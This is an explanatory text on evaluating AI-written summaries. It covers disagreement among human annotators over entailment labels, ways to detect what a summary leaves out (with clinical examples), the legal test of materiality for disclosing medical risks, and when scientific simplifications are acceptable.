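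When Liu and colleagues also let the checkers search the web, the score for human-written summaries on SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets. They conclude that the writers had added true background for lay readers, which a check against the source alone had counted as error. The higher score supports the view that the additions were true, but it is weaker evidence for their other claim, that writers add facts on purpose while models mostly invent them. GPT-5.4 did all the checking, including of its own summaries.

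The source-only scores also suggest that a high pass mark can be unrealistic. The human summaries averaged between 0.80 and 0.85 on the other four datasets, so an editor who required 90% of claims to match the source would reject the average human summary on all five. The checkers probably failed some claims by mistake, and other failed claims may be additions that an editor would welcome.

An editor can avoid much of this confusion by deciding what a summary may add before anyone checks it, and by recording separately whether the report supports each claim and whether the claim is true. A summary of the trial for a regulator might have to stay within the report, so the remark that kidney disease can raise blood pressure would fail. A leaflet for patients could keep the remark if someone had confirmed it in a medical reference. Claims that come from the report may also need to be checked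 for truth, since a summary could accurately repeat a misprinted figure.

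## Handling disagreement about what follows from a text

Judges given the same source and instructions still disagree about whether the source supports a claim. Some dataset builders discard the disputed pairs of source and claim, as the organisers of the first shared task on entailment did. Others collect five labels for each pair and keep the majority label. Both groups treat disagreement as error that a better or larger panel would remove. Researchers have since tested this by having far more people label the same sentences, and disagreement remained on some pairs.

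### What happens as judges are added

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person used a slider, running from definitely false to definitely true, to rate how likely the second sentence was given the first. They removed 14 people whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's and others who had given too few usable answers. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

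If people disagreed only because of noise around one right answer, their answers to a pair should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted most of the answers with both a single curve and a mixture that could use several curves, then tested how well each predicted 10 answers they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. In 20% of pairs, the mixture gave substantial weight to a second group of judges and generally predicted the held-back answers at least as well as the single curve did. In one such pair, judges split over whether swatting something necessarily means using force.

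Missing context does not seem to explain the splits. In a second experiment, people judged pairs of single words, then pairs of sentences, then a sentence against a whole paragraph. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But judges also formed separate groups more often with sentences than with single words, and tiredness alone should scatter answers without grouping them.

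Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 items from two standard datasets, SNLI, which is based on image captions, and MNLI, which covers several kinds of writing and speech. People labelled each of these items as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To keep out careless workers, the researchers set an entry test of five easy items, hid more easy items among the real ones, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of the hidden items right.

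One study had 100 new judges label each of a set of items on which only three of the original five judges had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full sets. For example, three of the five original judges had said that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new judges chose neutral. Other items stayed divided, and the new judges split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

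### Separating mistakes from real differences

Collecting a hundred votes on an item doesn't show which votes were mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify mistakes by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four annotators, all with training in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of the MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and decided whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it now rejected all their explanations for it.

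The annotators had given 878 different labels across the 500 items, and about 15% were errors. The remaining 749 still averaged 1.5 per item. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that allows for several judges), rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

Under this definition, a label is an error only if the annotator who chose it later withdraws it. In one example, the text was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the claim was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the claim a contradiction and later withdrew the label. It counts as an error even though two colleagues found the explanation for it convincing. If an annotator stood by a mistaken label, it would count as a real difference.

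An unpopular label is often not a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the bottom 100 were errors. When the labels were ranked by how many approvals each had received from the other annotators, 47 of the bottom 100 were errors. Choosing 100 labels at random would find about 15.

Because the same people judged twice, their data also help show whether an item is hard for everyone or particular judges lean one way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr to estimate both effects.

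### Why judges disagree

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the likely causes of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI items into ten categories. The table gives five of them. An item can belong to more than one category.

| Likely cause | Example | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Items of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is probable but not certain | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd. Does he think it absurd? | 63, 35, 2 | 165 |
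| A word's meaning is loose | Technological advances come in waves. Do advances in electronics? | 82, 17, 1 | 124 |
| It is unclear whether two phrases refer to the same thing | Nur Jahan's father was Mughal prime minister. Was her husband? | 24, 45, 31 | 75 |
| The claim adds a small detail | The text gives a share of empty beds, and the claim adds "said the report" | 97, 3, 0 | 51 |
| The claim is a question | "How did you get it?" against "How did you get your hands on this object?" | 45, 52, 3 | 15 |

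The first three rows concern wording and assumptions that readers fill in differently, which would cause trouble in any check of a summary. The problem with questions comes from the task itself, since a question is neither true nor false and the instructions did not cover them. Added details are more worrying for an editor, because almost everyone accepted a report that the source never mentions, which a strict faithfulness check ought to reject.

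Jiang and de Marneffe inferred these causes by reading the sentences, without reasons from the judges. They later helped to build LiveNLI, a set of 122 re-labelled items for which judges explained each choice as they made it. According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, these explanations show that people sometimes give the same label for different reasons.

If the causes were visible in the grammar, a program could predict which claims would divide readers. Testing this requires a measure of disagreement, and the usual one is entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree and highest when they split evenly. One ChaosNLI text reads "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and the claim is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of 100 judges, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Its *label distribution*, the share of judges who gave each answer, is therefore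 0.25, 0.49 and 0.26, and its entropy is

H = −(0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 + 0.26 log₂ 0.26) ≈ 1.51 bits

With three labels the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so these judges were close to an even split.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals do. A program sorted the 3,113 claims into four classes by these words. The classes explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy between items. A model using 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained 5.0% on items it had not seen. It correctly distinguished items of above-median entropy from those below 61% of the time, compared with 50%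 for guessing. The tourist office item contains none of the words that define the special classes.

Only Choi checked the program's output by hand. The program also ignores conditionals and questions, so a better program might find more. Every item comes from the low-agreement sample, where entropy varies less than in ordinary text. Even so, searching a summary for "not" and "most" is unlikely to show an editor which claims readers will dispute.

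### What accuracy means on a divided item

A checker that always answers "neutral" on the tourist office item is right every time if the reference is the majority label. If the reference is a judge drawn at random from the 100, it is right 49% of the time, and no other fixed answer does better. Two judges drawn at random agree only 36% of the time, so the checker agrees with people more often than they agree with one another by always giving the most popular answer. On an item like this, accuracy measures only agreement with whoever supplied the reference.

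Disagreement among judges therefore limits how high a checker can score. Suppose a test has 100 claims, and judges all agree on 80 and split on the other 20 as they did on the tourist office item. The best possible average agreement with a randomly drawn judge is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.49) / 100, or about 90%. A checker that scored 97% against one person's labels would probably have learned that person's habits.

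Nie and colleagues recruited a second panel of 100 people to label 200 items from each dataset. The two panels' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. A perfect checker could match a panel's majority slightly more often, because chance partly decides that majority when opinion is almost evenly split. The second panel's majority matched the original five-person labels on only 78% and 66% of the items, respectively. So a checker that reproduced the majority view of 100 screened readers would appear to be wrong on about a third of these MNLI items when tested against the published labels. The maximum score is higher on the full datasets, where most items are less contested.

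### Ways of dealing with it

Majority vote takes little effort, gives a definite answer and removes occasional mistakes, but it discards the size of the majority. The result also depends on the voting rule. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of human-labelled summaries that use different rules. In QAGS-C, a sentence is labelled faithful if two of three experts judge it so. In SummEval, a summary is labelled faithful only if all three experts give it the top score, so a single dissent changes the label.

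More votes make the most common label more stable. If the 100 judges of the tourist office item represent readers in general, a panel of five would give neutral at least three votes only 48% of the time and another label at least three votes 22% of the time. In the remaining 30%, no label would get three. With 100 judges, neutral would come first about 99% of the time. But about half the judges would still choose another label, however many judges there were.

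**Adjudication** means having someone judge disputed cases again. It suits cases where a judge probably missed something, and concentrates effort where labels are doubtful. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and the 1,600 in SummEval. They then re-judged cases where the two models and the published label did not all agree, 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. Where both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%.

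Some of the old labels are probably wrong, but these figures are weak evidence of how many. The two adjudicators were among the study's authors, saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, and worked from their own definitions of hallucination. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. If discussion did not settle a case, a vote decided it, and each model had one of the five votes. The updated SummEval figures also assume that the 142 cases nobody re-judged would have turned out like the first 100.

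The design also favoured the models. As in the labelling by Ding and colleagues, nobody rechecked the labels that all the models accepted, so the rate of three-way agreement could only go up. A fairer version would hide which verdicts came from models and mix in a random sample of the undisputed cases.

Graded scales let judges express degrees of confidence, which suits the many claims that are probable but not certain. But people use scales differently, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had to rescale each person's answers before comparing them. An average can also mislead. If half the judges put a claim at 10 out of 100 and half at 90, the average is 50, a score that no judge gave.

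**Keeping the distribution** avoids this, and both Nie and colleagues and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend testing whether models can predict it. It is expensive because each item needs many labels. Models were also bad at predicting the distribution in 2020. By that year's study's main measure, no model came closer to the human shares on the MNLI items than a baseline that gave each label a third. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the 2020 models that were better at picking the majority label were not reliably better at predicting the shares.

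An editor still has to decide whether to publish the summary, and the distribution of judges' labels isn't enough to settle that. Jiang and de Marneffe make this point about fact-checking, and suggest keeping every label that at least 20 of 100 judges chose. The tourist office item would keep all three labels, so an editor would correctly see that the claim is disputed, but the cutoff of 20 is arbitrary.

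They also point out that the same distribution can arise in two ways. Everyone may share one uncertain inference, as with Sir James's nod, or different people may read the sentence differently. An editor could add a word such as "probably" in the first case but would need to rewrite the sentence in the second. Suppose 70 of 100 patients take "it cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg" as a report of what happened in the drug group, and 30 take it as the drug's own effect. The sentence would pass a majority vote, although 30 patients would overestimate the drug's effect. Asking a few of them to explain their answers would reveal the second reading.

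### Noise or information

Many people who build tests for checkers regard disagreement as a defect in the labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, describe the ideal as many expert annotators in perfect agreement, and their benchmark has up to six labels per sample. They found that label noise significantly impairs detectors when it depends on the item, as human mistakes do. Their position is most convincing for long sources. Some of their sources are as long as 94,000 characters, and an annotator who overlooks the one sentence that contradicts a claim has made a mistake, whatever the other annotators think.

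The opposing view is that disagreement is information about the text and its readers. Barbara Plank, one of the researchers behind VariErr, calls it "human label variation" to distinguish it from error. On this view, a single label for the tourist office item would misrepresent how people understand the sentence, and a checker trained on such labels would give confident answers where readers disagree. However, this view can be used to excuse careless labeling, since any wrong answer could be defended as a perspective.

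The two sides differ mainly over how much disagreement would remain if every judge had seen the relevant passage and the other judges' reasons. VariErr comes closest to testing this, and its results support both sides. Annotators withdrew about one label in seven, but many items still had more than one label that at least one annotator stood by. However, its items were contested from the start and its texts are short, so it provides little evidence of how often judges of a long report miss something.

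An editor can use the same procedure on a small scale. Two or three judges label each claim and write a reason. Those who disagree then read one another's reasons, with names removed, and judge again. The editor corrects the labels that judges withdraw and treats any remaining disagreement as a sign that readers may disagree too.

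## Checking what a summary or a piece of advice leaves out

Checking each claim in a summary can miss what the summary leaves out. The AI summary of the blood pressure trial never mentions kidney disease, so a checker could compare every claim in it with the source and not come across the exclusion. To find the omission, someone has to start from the source, decide which facts belonged in the summary, and check the summary for each one.

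Checking a summary against a list of facts it should include is easier than making the list. The checker asks whether the summary entails each fact, whereas a faithfulness check asks whether the source entails each claim in the summary. *Coverage* is the share of the listed facts that the summary conveys, often with more weight on the more important ones. A coverage score can be no more reliable than the list, since it doesn't count omitted facts that are missing from the list too.

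Reviewing a list does little to fill its gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them. After subtracting the rate at which the models objected to sound keys, the detection rate was about 30% for wrong additions and 9% for omissions, and the 9% could be due to chance. A reviewer can see a wrong item on the page but has to think of a missing one, which the key's author had already failed to do. A review that only strikes out mistakes therefore leaves a list even less complete. The models were mostly open-weight ones that answered without step-by-step reasoning. On tasks where a simple rule defined the right answers, reasoning largely closed a related gap between judging items and listing them, but no such rule defines what belongs in a summary.

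### Counting what human summarisers chose

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, draws its list of expected content from several people's summaries of the same source. It assumes that no single summary is best. As *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes it, annotators extract small units of content from the human summaries and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Annotators then check which units occur in the summary under test.

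*A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) gives the score for a summary with *k* units as

score = (sum of the weights of its units) / (sum of the *k* largest weights)

Suppose four people summarise the blood pressure trial.

| Unit | Weight | In the AI summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure fell by 8 mmHg with the drug | 4 | Yes |
| Pressure fell by 3 mmHg with the placebo | 3 | No |
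| 12% on the drug reported dizziness | 3 | No |
| The trial had 400 people | 2 | Yes |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 1 | No |
| The trial excluded people with kidney disease | 1 | No |

The AI summary conveys units worth 4 + 2 = 6. The best two units are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the summary scores 6/7, or 0.86. This score is high even though the summary omits the placebo result, both dizziness rates and the exclusion.

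The score is high partly because the formula divides a summary's weight by the highest weight possible for the same number of units. A summary that gave only the fall of 8 mmHg would score a perfect 4/4. Adding the kidney exclusion to the AI summary would lower its score to 7/10, because its three units would be worth 7 and the best three are worth 10. Dividing by the total weight of 14 instead would give the AI summary 0.43, or 0.50 with the exclusion, but then no short summary could score well.

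The score also depends on how annotators treat other content. If they count "side effects were rare" as a unit, it has a weight of 0 because none of the four people wrote it, and the AI summary's score drops to 6/10. It would drop by the same amount if the statement were true.

The weights depend on who wrote the summaries. For a patient with kidney disease, the exclusion is probably the most important fact in the report, yet its weight is 1 because only one of four people writing for a general reader included it. Four kidney specialists might all have included it. Recruiting more writers does not complete the list either. *Artemis* (2020) reports that Nenkova and Passonneau found that the number of units keeps growing as they add summaries, which supports the view that different people consider different facts important.

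As with claims, the score also depends on how finely annotators divide the text. *QAPyramid* (2024) replaces hand-written units with questions, such as "Who reported dizziness?", and their answers, both built by fixed rules. This makes the units more consistent, but the human reference summary still determines which facts they cover.

### Other sources for the list

The simplest alternative is to compare the text with one reference written by an expert. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* does this for hospital discharge instructions. It defines an omission as missing information from the reference that is "clinically salient" and necessary for safe and effective care, so someone has to judge both salience and necessity. The paper gives examples of omissions but does not report how often they occurred, because the researchers found errors too difficult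 to label reliably.

References also have gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the collection with the higher average, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. A concise note may reasonably leave out some of those facts, but a check against such a reference would miss any fact that the reference also omits.

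An editor can also write down questions that a reader must be able to answer from the summary alone. For the trial, these might include "Did the trial include people with my illness?" and "How much more common was dizziness with the drug?" The AI summary answers neither. Writing the questions makes the editor think about a particular reader, but the questions cover only the readers the editor thought of.

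Experts can instead write a checklist for each task, and graders who use rubrics include such items as completeness criteria. *Beyond Omission* (2026) tested three models in Bengali and English against lists of "required information units". Two of the three did clearly worse in Bengali on measures of coverage and success, but a count of critical omissions showed no difference between the languages. The count missed the gap because an answer can mention a required item and still get it wrong, or give a safeguard without its condition. "Side effects were rare" has this problem, since a grader who checks only whether the summary mentions side effects would pass it. Graders can avoid this by recording "omitted", "incorrect" and "insufficient" as separate verdicts.

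Models don't rate importance reliably without instructions. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade how much each clinical detail in a set mattered, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.18, barely above chance. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the two tests used different graders and details.

Hospitals have one more source, the summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a model that predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would draw on when summarising the stay. For a new patient, a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Sentences the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

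Two doctors reviewed ten possible omissions for each of 25 admissions, flagged by a system that had learned from past summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of the 250 as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71, so they disagreed about the other 70. The system did better than one in which GPT-5 mini rated the importance of each sentence, for which the figures were 83 and 17. Lin and colleagues included no deliberately bad candidates, so it is unclear how readily the doctors would have approved one. They also didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission.

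A list learned this way also reproduces the habits of the people who wrote the summaries. If clinicians routinely leave out a fact that matters, the model will learn to treat it as unimportant.

### Testing whether a summary depends on a fact

Most methods look for a chosen fact by comparing it with the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change the source instead and measure the effect on a language model:

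1. Replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, for example "12% reported dizziness" with "20% reported dizziness".
2. Have the model compute how probable the unchanged summary is, given the original source and then given the altered one.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

In symbols,

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered source and ℓ the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word). A summary that gives the 12% figure becomes less probable when the source gives 20%, so Δ is large. The probability of a summary that never mentions dizziness should barely change. A small Δ is therefore evidence of an omission. Using up to three different replacements and averaging the results makes the score less dependent on any one of them.

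Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a particular fact. With averaging, four open-weight models reached an AUC-ROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that only compared the texts scored at most 0.64, but none of them used a large current model, which might do much better at deciding whether a short summary contains a given fact.

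The controls, run without averaging, show where the signal comes from.

| Change to the source | AUC-ROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the chosen fact | 0.71–0.78 |
| Delete the chosen fact | 0.73–0.79 |
| Use a replacement meant for another example | 0.53–0.55 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.49–0.53 |
| Replace the chosen fact, then subtract the effect of merely rewording it | 0.59–0.62 |

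Altering the wrong passage gives results close to guessing, so the method responds to the chosen fact. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changes the summary's probability. After Karkehabadi and colleagues adjust for this, most of the advantage over guessing disappears, so the score partly measures how much wording the summary shares with the source. A summary that states the fact in different words could therefore be scored as leaving it out.

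An automated check also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 test pairs, although removing those pairs changed the scores little. In some pairs the "omission" is only vaguer wording, such as "a large share" instead of "nearly three quarters".

Karkehabadi and colleagues state that choosing which facts to evaluate is outside the method's scope. The method could help an editor check whether a summary reflects the kidney exclusion, but only if the editor had already thought to look for it.

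### How often clinical summaries leave things out

The largest study in which doctors counted omissions in AI-written medical texts is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The team works for Tortus, which makes note-taking software for doctors. Fifty doctors reviewed 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They marked a transcript sentence as omitted if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note, and a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it.

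Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, with 3.8 per note compared with 0.4. The reported rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, understate this gap because the first is a share of 49,590 transcript sentences and the second is a share of 12,999 note sentences. The doctors judged that 17% of the omissions and 44% of the hallucinations could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Among these major errors, omissions were still more than three times as common.

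Other studies count differently. Lin and colleagues cite two evaluations by clinicians, one of patient chart summaries and one of emergency department summaries. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares a single model's advice on treating strokes with that of a system in which several model-based agents share the work.

| AI-written text | Omissions | Hallucinations |
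|---|---|---|
| 450 consultation notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| 147 chart summaries | 46 in total | 5 in total |
| GPT-4 emergency department summaries | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Stroke advice, single model | Mean rate of 38.5% | Mean rate of 33.6% |
| Stroke advice, several agents | Mean rate of 24.5% | Mean rate of 20.6% |

Omissions are the more common error in every row, but the figures can't be compared across rows. The counts also depend on what reviewers consider relevant, so a stricter panel would find more omissions in the same notes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that human-written notes average about four omissions, so the 3.8 in AI-written notes may be no worse than usual practice. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the study behind the GPT-4 row, found that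 individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

The prompt greatly affects how much a summary leaves out. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, rewriting a prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note increased major omissions from 24 to 47.

### Whether models notice missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot missing text in a very easy setting. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were gone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into the poems and code changes, the three models they tested this way found nearly all of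 them in the poems and scored at least 86.2 on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its input, has nothing to act on at a gap. Placing a marker at each gap improved results by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every missing line, because each one is an exact string. It can't check a summary this way, because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose.

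Fox and colleagues studied the harder case of clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They had models score both notes against the transcript, using eight kinds of prompt. With ties counted as half, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. When given one note at a time, as in real use, the models did not detect omissions at an acceptable rate of false alarms with any of the prompts. Telling the models to look for omissions, asking them eight times and optimising the prompt automatically did not solve the problem.

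Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A version that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound notes. A version that did it all in one prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. The single-prompt version worked only with step-by-step reasoning, which the eight prompts ran without. Both versions did badly when a note had stated a fact twice and the researchers had removed only one of the statements. A cruder version, which checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of sound notes, since no real note contains everything a patient mentioned. Fox's company sells evaluation tools that use model judges, but most of these results reflect poorly on such tools.

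People also miss omissions, though perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the other errors.

### How true advice misleads by silence

Omissions are especially risky in advice because readers draw conclusions from what an adviser does not mention. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people normally assume a speaker is cooperating with them. Part of cooperating is following the *maxim of quantity*, which is to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy,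 although the teacher never wrote that.

An omission can also give false reassurance. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has kidney disease and asks whether drug A would suit her. It replies, "In a 12-week trial, drug A lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did, and 88% of patients who took it reported no dizziness." The source supports all of this, but the trial excluded people with kidney disease. Because she mentioned her condition, she expects an adviser who knows about the exclusion to tell her. The reply doesn't mention it, so she will probably conclude that the results apply to her.

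Readers who see no exception mentioned may conclude that there is none, depending on what they believe about the writer. They will not assume that the same sentence in a headline covers every exception. An editor can therefore prevent the wrong conclusion by stating a limit, such as "This summary does not cover who was excluded from the trial", without adding the missing facts. But the summary would help a patient with kidney disease more if it said that the trial excluded people with that condition.

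Leaving out a comparison has a similar effect. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a paper on misinformation, uses a language model to sort omissions by type. One example in its prompt is leaving out comparative data to exaggerate or play down a statistic. Omitting the placebo result from the trial summary distorts the statistic in this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

Grice's maxim does not specify which facts a checker should look for. The facts an answer needs depend on its purpose, so the chatbot's reply might be adequate for a healthy 50-year-old. An answer that included everything would break the maxim by giving more than its purpose requires, and a patient may overlook the exclusion in a list of thirty facts.

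### What a patient would find significant

Courts face the same question when a patient claims that a doctor failed to mention a risk. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes whose baby had a 9–10% risk of getting its shoulders stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured the baby.

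The lower courts had applied the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. For disclosing risks, the Supreme Court replaced it with a test of materiality. A risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternative treatments.

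The *Bolam* test, the Pyramid method and OmitEHR all base the list of what to include on what people in a given group usually do. If every doctor in a hospital left the risk to diabetic mothers out of their letters to patients, a system that learned from those letters would treat the omission as normal. The materiality test instead starts from the person who has to make the decision.

The court said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, how much the patient values the benefits, and the alternatives. In an Australian case the court relied on, a patient who was already blind in one eye risked going blind in the other. So a rule such as "mention every side effect that affects more than 1% of patients" would be easy to program but wouldn't match the legal standard. For the blood pressure trial, the rule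 would require mentioning the dizziness but not the kidney exclusion, which has no percentage.

Applying the test takes a good deal of judgement, because someone has to decide how much of a patient's life counts as part of their "position", what a reasonable person in it would care about, and what the doctor should have known. Doctors need not disclose risks to patients who don't want to know, in emergencies, or when they reasonably believe the information would seriously harm the patient's health. They also have to explain the risks in a way the patient can understand, and the court held that "bombarding the patient with technical information" does not fulfil the duty. The judges accepted that the new test would make the outcome of cases less predictable, but considered this acceptable in order to protect patients from risks they would not have chosen to take.

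The ruling concerns doctors, but an editor can ask the same question. A printed leaflet isn't written for one particular patient, so the editor has to imagine several, such as someone with kidney disease or someone who drives for a living and cannot risk getting dizzy, and list what each would want to know. A chatbot can use what the user has already said, and if the user hasn't mentioned other illnesses, it can ask about them before giving advice on drug A.

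## Judging whether an explanation simplifies acceptably

Writers who explain a subject to beginners leave out facts and also write sentences that are strictly false. Physics teachers tell pupils that gravity has the same strength at every height, and chemistry teachers treat gas molecules as points that take up no room. *True Enough*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Catherine Elgin, gives the example of astronomers, who may calculate the paths of the planets as if each planet were a single point.

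An editor can judge a simplification by asking what it will cause a reader to get wrong. The answer depends on what that reader wants to know. This is a better check than requiring every sentence to be true, which would reject simplified explanations that teach pupils real physics and accept an explanation made of true sentences that leaves the reader with a wrong idea.

### Approximations and idealisations

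*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of simplification. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the real thing. An *idealisation* is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real thing.

Norton's example is an object falling through air. If the resistance grows in proportion to the speed, the object's speed after *t* seconds is

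v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the air resistance. Keeping only the first term gives the school formula v = gt, which is an approximation. Suppose *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *k* is 0.1 per second. After one second the school formula gives 9.8 m/s and the full formula 9.3, an error of 5%. After ten seconds they give 98 and 62, an error of 58%.

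The matching idealisation is an object falling in a vacuum, which the school formula describes exactly. This carries an extra risk, because readers can draw other conclusions that hold in a vacuum but not in air, such as that a parachute would be useless or that a feather would fall as fast as a hammer. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if the question is whether they float.

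Some approximations have no suitable stand-in that readers could picture. Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, and the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. An endless cylinder of the same radius, which seems the natural thing to tell readers to picture, has a ratio of 2. That is about 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further does not remove the error.

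Norton does not set a limit on how inexact an approximation can be. He says that a 10% error may be good in one context and a serious mismatch in another.

### Why a false assumption can help

Philosophers of science have tried to explain when false assumptions are acceptable, and much of their discussion concerns gases. Boyle's law states that if the temperature of a gas stays the same, its pressure multiplied by its volume is roughly constant. The standard explanation, as described in Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics*, assumes that gas molecules never collide, although real ones collide all the time. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks this false assumption is useful because it indicates that collisions make no difference to the law.

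This suggests a test, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes for accounts of this kind. The test is to replace the false assumption with the correct one and see whether the model's predictions change much. If they don't, the false assumption was harmless.

Elgin holds that a statement need only be true enough, and that whether it is depends on the part it plays. A chemist can assume that gas molecules are points to derive a law about pressure, but a theory that presented this as a central fact about molecules would be unacceptable. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin also argues that scientists ought to ignore some details, because too much information hides patterns. When water drips from a tap, scientists can treat the stream as a vertical line and ignore gravity near the point where the drop breaks off. This shows why drops of different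 liquids have the same shape there, a similarity that someone who tracked every detail of each drip could miss.

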